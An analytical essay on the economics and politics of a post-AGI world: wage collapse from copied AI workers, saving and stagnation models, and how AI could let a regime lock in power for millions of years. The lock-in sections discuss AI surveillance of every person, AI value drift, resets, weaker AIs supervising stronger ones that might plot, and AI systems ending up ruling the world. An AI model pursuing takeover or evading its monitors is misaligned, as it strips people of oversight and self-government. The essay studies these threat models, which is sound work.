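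The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that copying digital workers could push wages much lower. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* is about computer emulations of human brains, but the reasoning applies to any software that can do a person's job. If a copy costs $2 an hour in hardware and electricity and earns $20, its owner will run another, and so will other owners. This continues until the wage falls to about $2 or the demand for hardware makes copies more expensive. A human who does the same work at the same speed can't charge more than the copies do.

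This is Malthus's argument with a much faster adjustment. In the earlier formula for how far productivity growth holds wages above subsistence, μ/(αγ), γ is the response of population to income. It was about 0.009 a year in preindustrial England. If 1 per cent more pay made the number of copies grow by an extra 10 per cent a year, γ would be 10. With α at 0.5, even productivity growth of 30 per cent a year would then keep wages only about 6 per cent above the cost of a copy. In medieval England, productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would have raised wages ninefold.

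AI could also push wages below what a person needs to live. A peasant's wage had to feed a family, or the number of peasants would fall. An AI copy needs only chips and electricity, which could eventually cost less than a human's food. If wages fell that far, people would depend on property, relatives or the state.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) is less bleak about the level of wages. Restrepo distinguishes work that is essential for growth from work that isn't. As computing power becomes more abundant, machines take over all the essential work, while people may keep some of the rest. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker. If the computers that could do a nurse's job would generate $60,000 a year in another use, the nurse can also earn $60,000. But computing power keeps growing while the number of workers doesn't, so labour's share of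 income falls towards zero.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a wider range of outcomes in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and suppose that machines master harder and harder ones. If there are always enough harder tasks for people to do, wages may rise forever. If human abilities have a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, and they can start falling earlier if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates demand for their labour elsewhere. Spirlet (2025), in *AI May Lift Wages — Then Crush Them, Professors Say*, reports that a Brookings Institution paper also predicts that wages will rise and then fall.

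Much of the disagreement is about what will be scarce. If computing power is scarce, people who can do work that would otherwise require it are valuable, and wages may stay high. If land or raw materials are scarce, each extra worker, human or machine, adds little. Korinek and Suh find that wages fall further when there are resources nobody can produce. Scarcity of land or raw materials seems more likely in the long run, because factories can make more chips but not more land.

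In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) consider who would receive the income that workers lose. They argue that capital and labour complemented each other in the past. Someone who kept buying hammers eventually ran out of workers to use them, which made hammers less valuable and workers more valuable. Robots could use the extra hammers, so the rich could go on accumulating capital without having to pay workers more. Patel expects the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up owning almost everything.

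Patience matters because returns compound. If two investors start with equal wealth and earn 10 per cent a year, but one reinvests 80 per cent of the earnings and the other 20 per cent, the first is about 17 times as rich as the second after 50 years. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, critically examines the assumptions that the essay combines, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays taxes on capital.

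### "Robots Are Us": how better machines could shrink saving

The investors Trammell and Patel describe save more and more. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) models an economy in which only workers save, and better technology can eventually make everyone poorer. The figures below come from the paper's 2018 revision.

In the model, people live for two periods of 30 to 40 years each. They work in the first, live on their savings in the second, and leave nothing to their children. Firms make goods from computer code and capital, such as buildings and equipment. Workers provide services, which the paper calls prayers, without machines. High-tech workers can either write code or provide services.

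At first, all code becomes useless after one period. Then an invention allows 70 per cent of it to survive into the next. This makes new code worth more, because coders can also sell the right to use it in later periods. Coders earn more, so some service workers switch to coding, and those who remain can charge more.

The boom ends as old code accumulates and firms need fewer new coders. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, a plain-language account of the model, Kotlikoff describes the young coders as competing with dead ones. Coders who are no longer needed go back to providing services, which pushes down the price of those services. Wages fall, so young people save less, and they spend part of their savings on the rights to old code instead of on new equipment. Old people use up their capital before they die.

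The results depend heavily on how much people save.

| | Young save 20% | Young save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages at their peak | +7.6% | +20.5% |
| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Capital in the long run | −65% | −35.8% |
| Interest rate in the long run | +110.2% | +78.0% |

*Change from the level before the invention*

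With low saving, the economy ends up with about 50 per cent more code but 65 per cent less capital. If code and capital matter equally in producing goods, the output of goods falls to √(1.5 × 0.35), or about 0.72 of its old level, which matches the paper's 28 per cent fall. National income falls much less, because coders return to services and the output of services rises by 27.4 per cent. People who are young when the invention arrives gain the equivalent of 14.2 per cent in lifetime welfare, while those born in the long run lose 16.5 per cent.

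When saving is high, wages still end slightly below where they started, but people are better off because they earn more interest. Benzell and colleagues therefore recommend taxing the high-tech workers who gain from the boom and investing the revenue, which would keep capital and wages from falling.

The mechanism is coherent, but it is doubtful that it would cause stagnation after AGI. If parents left enough to their children, saving would not depend on wages, and Benzell and colleagues accept that the decline would not happen. Owners of AI companies could hardly spend all their wealth before they died. In the model, technology also improves only once, and people write all the new code. In one variant, where any number of firms can use the same code at once and its owners can charge all of them, people are 11.5 per cent better off in the long run. The model also predicts rising interest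 rates, but Benzell and colleagues note that real rates had fallen steadily since the mid-1980s.

Saving could still greatly affect how fast the economy grows. In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, annual growth is either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending only on how saving responds to automation (EconoTimes, *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*, 2026). Households with no savings lose heavily in the model.

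*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes another way automation could backfire. Suppose ten firms compete, and each can save 30 by replacing a worker. Each replacement also reduces spending, which costs the ten firms 60 in lost profit, or 6 each. A firm therefore gains 24 by replacing its own worker, but when all ten do the same, each saves 30 and loses 60. This could cause a painful slump, but it seems unlikely to last for centuries, since a government could end it with the tax on automation that the paper proposes.

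### How stagnation could still arrive

Growth might end without AGI because the number of inventors falls. Fertility is already below the level that replaces the population in more than half of the world's countries. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, from 2022, Charles Jones, the same economist who works with Tonetti, shows what happens to ideas if the population keeps shrinking. Let g be today's growth rate of productivity, n the rate at which the population shrinks, and β a measure of how quickly ideas become harder to find. Productivity then levels off at

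(1 + βg/n)^(1/β)

times its present level. With β at 3, which matches the eightfold rise in research for each doubling of ideas, growth of 2 per cent a year and a population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the answer is the cube root of 7, or 1.9. Income per head would not quite double, most of the rise would come in the first century, and after that it would hardly change while the population dwindled. In the Malthusian economies, stagnation came with as many people as the land could support. Here it would come with fewer and fewer people, most of them richer than anyone in Qing China.

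The result requires the population to shrink for a very long time. Some groups have much larger families than others, and if their children do the same, these groups will eventually make up most of the population, which will then grow again. AI that did research would also make new ideas less dependent on the number of people, so this route to stagnation matters mainly if AGI never arrives or if governments prevent it.

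AGI could also end growth by speeding up the discovery of everything worth discovering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines technological maturity as a state in which productivity and control over nature are close to the physical maximum. After that, output can grow only by using more matter and energy.

Fast growth would quickly exhaust nearby supplies of energy. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 10 per cent a year, it would equal that sunlight in about 90 years and the entire output of the Sun in about 320. Greater efficiency would postpone the limit but not remove it. In the 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky calculated that if the economy grew by only 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's.

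Settling other stars wouldn't sustain exponential growth either. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, t³. Its growth rate is 3/t, which is 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years and 0.03 per cent after 10,000. Output would still increase, but at an ever lower percentage rate, and population growth could absorb the increase.

Income per head at technological maturity might be high or low. If people limited their own numbers and those of any AI workers who counted as members of society, everyone could stay very rich even though incomes never rose again. If AI copies multiplied freely, the Malthusian equilibrium would return, with income per head falling to the cost of running a copy. Population growth could push incomes all the way down to that level this time, because no new techniques would arrive to raise them.

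People could also stop progress deliberately. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Such a slowdown would delay growth from AI, but human researchers would continue to improve other technologies. If a ban on AI research became permanent, the world would again depend on human inventors, whose numbers may soon fall. Stagnation could then follow over a century or two, as in Jones's model. A halt would cause stagnation sooner only if it covered almost every kind of new technology.

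## Whether AI could keep a hierarchy, or stagnation itself, in place

An economy can grow while the same people stay on top, as Tokugawa Japan's did for two and a half centuries. AGI might let a ruling group hold on for much longer, whether or not incomes rise. The most detailed argument for this is in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which contends that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The paper says little about whether anyone would build one.

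They use "lock-in" to mean a sharp and lasting fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future. The feature need not be a hierarchy. Permanent protection of democratic voting would count as lock-in, and so would human extinction. If colonists left for the stars in so many directions that nobody could ever govern them all again, that would also count, even if life in the colonies kept changing.

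### Four causes of change

Finnveden and colleagues discuss why governments failed to last in the past and how AGI might remove each cause.

Many states fell to foreigners. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost the war. Foreigners can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no foreigners. No world government has ever existed, but one has been technically possible for only a short time, so this is weak evidence that none ever will.

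Ageing and death force every ruler to hand over power eventually. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. AI systems don't age, and new medicine might stop humans from ageing. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. The gain is small because most dictators lose power in other ways first. If AI removed those other dangers, old age would become the main limit on a dictator's rule, and stopping ageing would extend that rule by much more.

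New technology can favour new values. Farming encouraged hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear at technological maturity, when nothing important remained to invent. It might disappear sooner, because a new invention would hardly help outsiders against a coalition that already controlled most of the world's AI workers and weapons.

AGI would change rebellion more than any other cause of a hierarchy's collapse. A coup needs soldiers and officials who take part or stand aside, and loyal AI systems could replace them all. That would remove the main domestic threat that past rulers faced, since people outside the elite rarely overthrew them. A popular revolt would have to defeat an army of machines that would not defect.

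Ordinary people would also lose bargaining power. A king who took too much grain eventually had fewer taxpayers, and English labourers could demand higher wages after the Black Death because landlords needed them. Rulers who got their food and weapons from machines would lose nothing if everyone else stopped working. The hierarchy would then depend on rights to what machines produce, and the rulers could support everyone else generously or not at all.

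A very cautious regime could assign a separate AI to watch each person. In 2022, computers that could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, which no state could afford for a whole population. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slower rate, the cost would drop to about $2,400 a year after twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to go this far. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

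### What a million years would require

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime needs a chance of ending of about 0.00007 per cent each year. A state with a half-life of 200 years has a yearly chance of 0.35 per cent, which is five thousand times as high.

Removing most of the dangers would not be enough. Suppose foreign attack accounts for 0.15 percentage points of the 0.35 per cent, coups and revolts for 0.10, and failed successions and new technology for 0.05 each. If AGI removed all of these dangers except foreign attack, the half-life would rise from 200 years to only about 460.

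Natural disasters alone would probably end the regime within a million years if it were as fragile as humanity is now. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that they destroy humanity, or permanently ruin its civilisation, at about 1 in 10,000 this century. That is 0.0001 per cent a year, which would leave a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years even with no other dangers. Finnveden and colleagues argue that machines would be hardier than people. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which kills the plants that people and animals eat. AI systems with nuclear power could keep running until the sky cleared.

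A design that faces a constant, known hazard can have a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million years. A design that is equally likely to be almost perfect or to fail within a century has about the same chance. Finnveden and colleagues express their confidence in roughly the second way. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, leaving aside an encounter with aliens. Counts of past states can't settle whether they are right, because no past state had AGI.

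### Copies, resets and votes

Founders can write down what they want, but later officials have to interpret it. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a whole mind that could answer new questions, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had learned the founders' goals in detail. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

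A stored mind is a long string of digits, and faulty hardware occasionally changes one. The institution can repair such damage with error correction. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and restore each digit to the value that most copies have. Suppose that each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in a year, a far higher rate than in real hardware, and that the copies fail independently.

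| Copies | Chance that most are wrong after a year | Half-life of the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2 million years |

Each extra pair of copies reduces the risk about thirtyfold, so about a dozen more copies would protect a billion digits as well as seven copies protect one. Error-correcting codes need much less storage than plain copying. If the copies were kept far apart, a local disaster would not destroy them all.

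An AI's goals can change even when its hardware works perfectly, and error correction can't prevent this. An AI that helps run a government has to keep learning. If its values are mixed in with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning may slowly alter them, a process called value drift.

One remedy is to reset the AI. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of drifting on each day of continuous work, the chance that it has drifted after a year is about 31 per cent. If the institution restores the original version every night, the chance that it has drifted at any given time never exceeds 0.1 per cent. This would apply the idea behind China's rotation of magistrates much more thoroughly. But an AI that forgets everything each night can't finish a long project. For longer work, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AIs with less experience should supervise those with more. One AI might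 spend a year designing a power station, for example, while copies that had studied the problem only briefly approved each step.

For important decisions, the institution could start up many copies of the original mind, show them the evidence in different orders and let them vote. A majority vote removes random drift just as extra copies remove random errors, but it doesn't help when the same argument misleads every copy. If that has a 0.01 per cent chance of happening each year, the half-life is about 6,900 years, however many copies vote.

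Shared mistakes are probably the more serious danger, since copies of one mind have the same blind spots. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that when the copies can't agree, a cautious institution could pick a safe compromise and keep the troublesome argument away from its AIs in future. It could also ban philosophy or, in the extreme case, stop all technological and social change so that its AIs never faced a question the founders had not considered.

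That is why Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth. Such stability would be compatible with "complete stagnation", by which they mean a halt to technological and social change as well as economic growth.

### Loyal machines and no equals

The argument assumes that people can align AI, which means making it reliably pursue the goals they intend. Nobody knows how to do this yet. Finnveden and colleagues think the founders of a lasting institution would face an easier version of the problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough for them. They could spend years checking it, because a dominant institution could ban faster but less reliable competitors. The AI's values would only have to be close to the founders' values, and the founders might prefer that to leaving the future to many generations of descendants with their own values.

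Finnveden and colleagues judged in 2023 that people could predict and control other people better than they could advanced AI systems. If the problem of predicting and controlling AI remains unsolved, they expect AI systems to end up ruling the world, rather than a return to ordinary human politics. They leave open how stable AI rule would be.

They also assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power. One could arise if most of the world's powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. MacAskill thinks a dominant country or alliance is fairly likely to emerge without such an agreement, because AGI could turn a small lead into a decisive one. A six-month lead makes a country 1.4 times as capable as a rival on the same path if their capabilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month.

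A lasting order might not need a single ruler. If defence took far fewer resources than attack, and continued to, several powers could keep what they had indefinitely. MacAskill thinks star systems might be this easy to defend. Their first owners could then hold them for ever, so it would matter a great deal how they were first allocated, whether by order of arrival, by auction or in some other way.

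### How ten years could become a million

A regime could start with a hazard rate above 0.00007 per cent and reduce it over time. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can expect to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

After 17 such periods, 1.3 million years would have passed. Leaders with a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each period would have a 42 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the risk started at 5 per cent but halved with every period, their chance would be about 90 per cent. To have a good chance of lasting that long, the leaders would therefore have to become safer over time, and they would face most of the danger early on.

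Leaders would also have a selfish reason to start making society more stable. AI can work much faster than people, so AGI might speed up invention, wars and shifts of power. If everything happened a hundred times as fast, a state with a half-life of 200 years would have a half-life of two years, and a 29 per cent chance of falling in any given year. Finnveden and colleagues point out that leaders who only wanted to survive for a normal lifetime might have to make society much more stable, and that making it more stable still might then take little more effort.

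MacAskill also describes ways to keep people from changing. A ruler could copy his own mind and make the copies his ministers and police chiefs. People might alter their own brains to make a religious or political belief unshakeable. Rulers could design new AI beings, and eventually children, who sincerely approved of the regime. They would not need surveillance, or the shunning that helped to sustain caste, to control a population designed to approve of them.

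A more general argument for lock-in is that a society with a small chance each year of entering a state it can't leave will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, it would probably do so within 700 years. But this argument assumes that the state is permanent, so it can't support the claim that lock-in would last. If lock-in instead had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, the society would be locked in only about 9 per cent of the time.

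MacAskill does not think total lock-in is certain. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Who would be at the top

AI might preserve a hierarchy while changing who belongs to its elite. The economist Branko Milanović, who helped develop the extraction ratio, and the historian Nils Gilman examine today's American elite in *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026). They start from James Burnham's 1941 prediction that managers would replace capitalists. Burnham was wrong, and in their view the managers became capitalists themselves. But they think he was right to ask who controls the means of production and what class that control creates.

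Milanović calls the result homoploutia, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". A homoploutic person is in the top tenth of the population for income from work, income from capital and total income. About 3 per cent of Americans qualify, compared with less than 1 per cent of Mexicans. The American share has risen steadily since the early 1980s, along with inequality, while mobility between generations has fallen.

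*La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026), the Italian version of the essay, explains why such families are so secure. They can live on their salaries when the stock market falls and on their investments if they lose their jobs. They also pass on their position through education. The essay cites the legal scholar Daniel Markovits, who calculates that what rich parents spend on a child's upbringing and schooling, beyond what a middle-class child gets, is equivalent to a $10 million inheritance. The elite can still claim that it earned its place and that others could do the same by studying hard.

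AI could undermine the salaries of homoploutic Americans, who have high incomes from both work and capital. They receive about $20,500 a year each from capital, or $82,000 for a family of four. If that family also earned $250,000 from work, losing the work would cost it three-quarters of its income. The richest 1 per cent of capital owners receive almost $100,000 each from capital, so a family of four would still have nearly $400,000. Most professionals would probably fall out of the elite. The remaining owners could no longer say that they were rich because they were useful, and children from poor families could no longer rise by becoming doctors or lawyers.

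Large fortunes could then become hereditary. Trammell and Patel note that big investors tend to earn higher returns than small ones, because they can hire better managers and have more investments to choose from. Between 1980 and 2010, American universities with larger endowments tended to earn higher rates of return on them.

*Dos Capital*, a blog post replying to Trammell and Patel, agrees that wealth would become ever more concentrated under their assumptions. But it doubts that humans would keep control of the world and remain the main owners of capital, and that everyone would respect property claims of any size forever. If AIs could own property, the best investors among them might end up with nearly everything. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* also argues that shares in an AI company would not protect anyone, including billionaires.

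These objections are strong because a share is worth something only while someone enforces the owner's claim. Early states seem to have made large inheritances last by defending them. After AGI, the lasting elite would probably be whoever controlled the AI that enforced the law, and rich people without that control could lose their wealth the way Chinese landlords lost their land.

### Rival powers

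Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make some societies stable for billions of years, though he calls this one of the weaker parts of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”* (Karnofsky, 2021). He thinks technology could greatly reduce change from ageing, disorder and natural disasters, but is less likely to end competition between societies, and a government with perfect control at home can still lose a war.

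Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about copied workers, pressed this objection on his blog Overcoming Bias. Karnofsky says Hanson's criticism implies a future in which competition fills the world with beings who work almost all the time, because their population grows until they must do so to survive. In this Malthusian equilibrium, income per head could stagnate indefinitely while rulers kept losing power to harder-working rivals. Hanson's objection therefore counts more against a lasting elite than against lasting stagnation.

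Finnveden and colleagues argue that if any ruler can build AI that works equally hard for any goal, a ruler who values leisure or art need not lose to one who values only conquest. But a ruler who spends more on leisure and art has less to reinvest, and over centuries even a small difference in growth rates produces an enormous gap in resources. Competition would still favour the rulers who reinvest most, unless defence were easy enough to protect the others.

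Karnofsky lists several ways military competition might end. The first developer of advanced AI could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries within months, the major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could turn out to be easy to defend. Otherwise, competition could continue indefinitely, with results that are either predictable, as Hanson expects, or unpredictable. Karnofsky is "far from confident" in his reasoning. Loyal AI servants would not protect a hierarchy from an enemy with better ones, so rival powers seem the best reason to doubt that any particular hierarchy would last for millions of years.

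### Displaced elites

Peter Turchin, who traces revolutions partly to an excess of people competing for elite positions, expects AI to make that excess worse. Earlier machines mostly replaced workers without degrees, whereas AI threatens lawyers and other professionals, who have the skills and connections to organise. In his theory, angry crowds rarely overthrow a government unless ambitious people shut out of the elite lead them.

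The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that AI eliminates jobs before the people who do them come to see themselves as a class, which is a reason to doubt that displaced professionals would organise. Programmers, for example, rarely think of themselves as labour until they have lost their jobs, and no major American technology company had a certified union until 2022. But Turchin's revolutionaries, such as law graduates without prospects, don't need a union because they can join or start a political party.

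Turchin is concerned with the next decade or so, when governments will still depend on human police and soldiers. A revolt in that period might succeed, but after AGI had replaced the police and soldiers, rebels could no longer hope that the army would change sides. The threat of revolt might speed up that replacement, because a government that feared revolt would want security forces that could not join the rebels. Even a successful revolution might leave the system of control in place and change only who ran it.

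### Growth or a halt

There is no direct evidence on whether rulers protected by AGI would choose stagnation, so any answer is an inference from their incentives and from what earlier rulers did.

Loyal AI soldiers and officials could make a ruler completely secure. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that such a ruler would allow growth, since they would gain from innovation without risking their power.

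AGI might also lead less secure rulers to allow growth, by weakening the political replacement effect. MacAskill describes AI-enforced treaties between countries, and a similar agreement within a country could credibly guarantee a ruler's income after he gave up office. He would then have less reason to fear innovation, provided he trusted the AI.

AGI gives even a secure ruler a new reason to stop progress, because more advanced AI servants might be less reliable. Human-level AIs can test one another fairly well, but they may not recognise a plot by a much more capable AI. Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution that never improved its AI would avoid this problem. It might even choose a less capable kind of AI because its goals were more stable, but it would then have to prevent everyone else from building anything better.

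How much a ruler would sacrifice for safety depends on his patience. Suppose his risk of losing power is 0.01 per cent a year if research continues and 0.001 per cent if he stops it. He can expect to rule for 10,000 years with research or 100,000 without. If he cares equally about every future year, he will stop research unless growth would make an average year at least ten times as good. If he values each year 2 per cent less than the one before, stopping research makes his rule worth only about 0.45 per cent more to him, and almost any benefit from growth would outweigh that gain. Kings in the past had little reason to think thousands of years ahead. A ruler who did not age might do so, and longer lives could therefore make stagnation more attractive.

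Rivals could give a ruler reason to continue research or to stop it. If a foreign power continued its research, a ruler who stopped would fall behind and might lose a war, as Russia lost the Crimean War. He could safely stop only if he dominated the world or if every major power accepted an enforceable agreement to stop. Once he was dominant, though, fear of a new rival would be a reason to stop research everywhere.

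A ruler might not have to stop all technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such progress alone would cause much value drift, so a cautious regime could restrict AI research, weapons and perhaps philosophy while allowing better medicine and housing. The Tokugawa shoguns restricted guns and foreign trade, and Japanese incomes still rose. Selective restrictions like theirs seem more likely than complete stagnation, at least at first, because growth would make the regime stronger and its subjects easier to satisfy.

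Rulers would be more tempted to stop innovation completely once they were so rich that further growth hardly improved their lives. But they could stop it too early for their own purposes. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals in one to two billion years, and a regime that stopped inventing before it could leave the Earth might not survive much longer than the plants and animals did.
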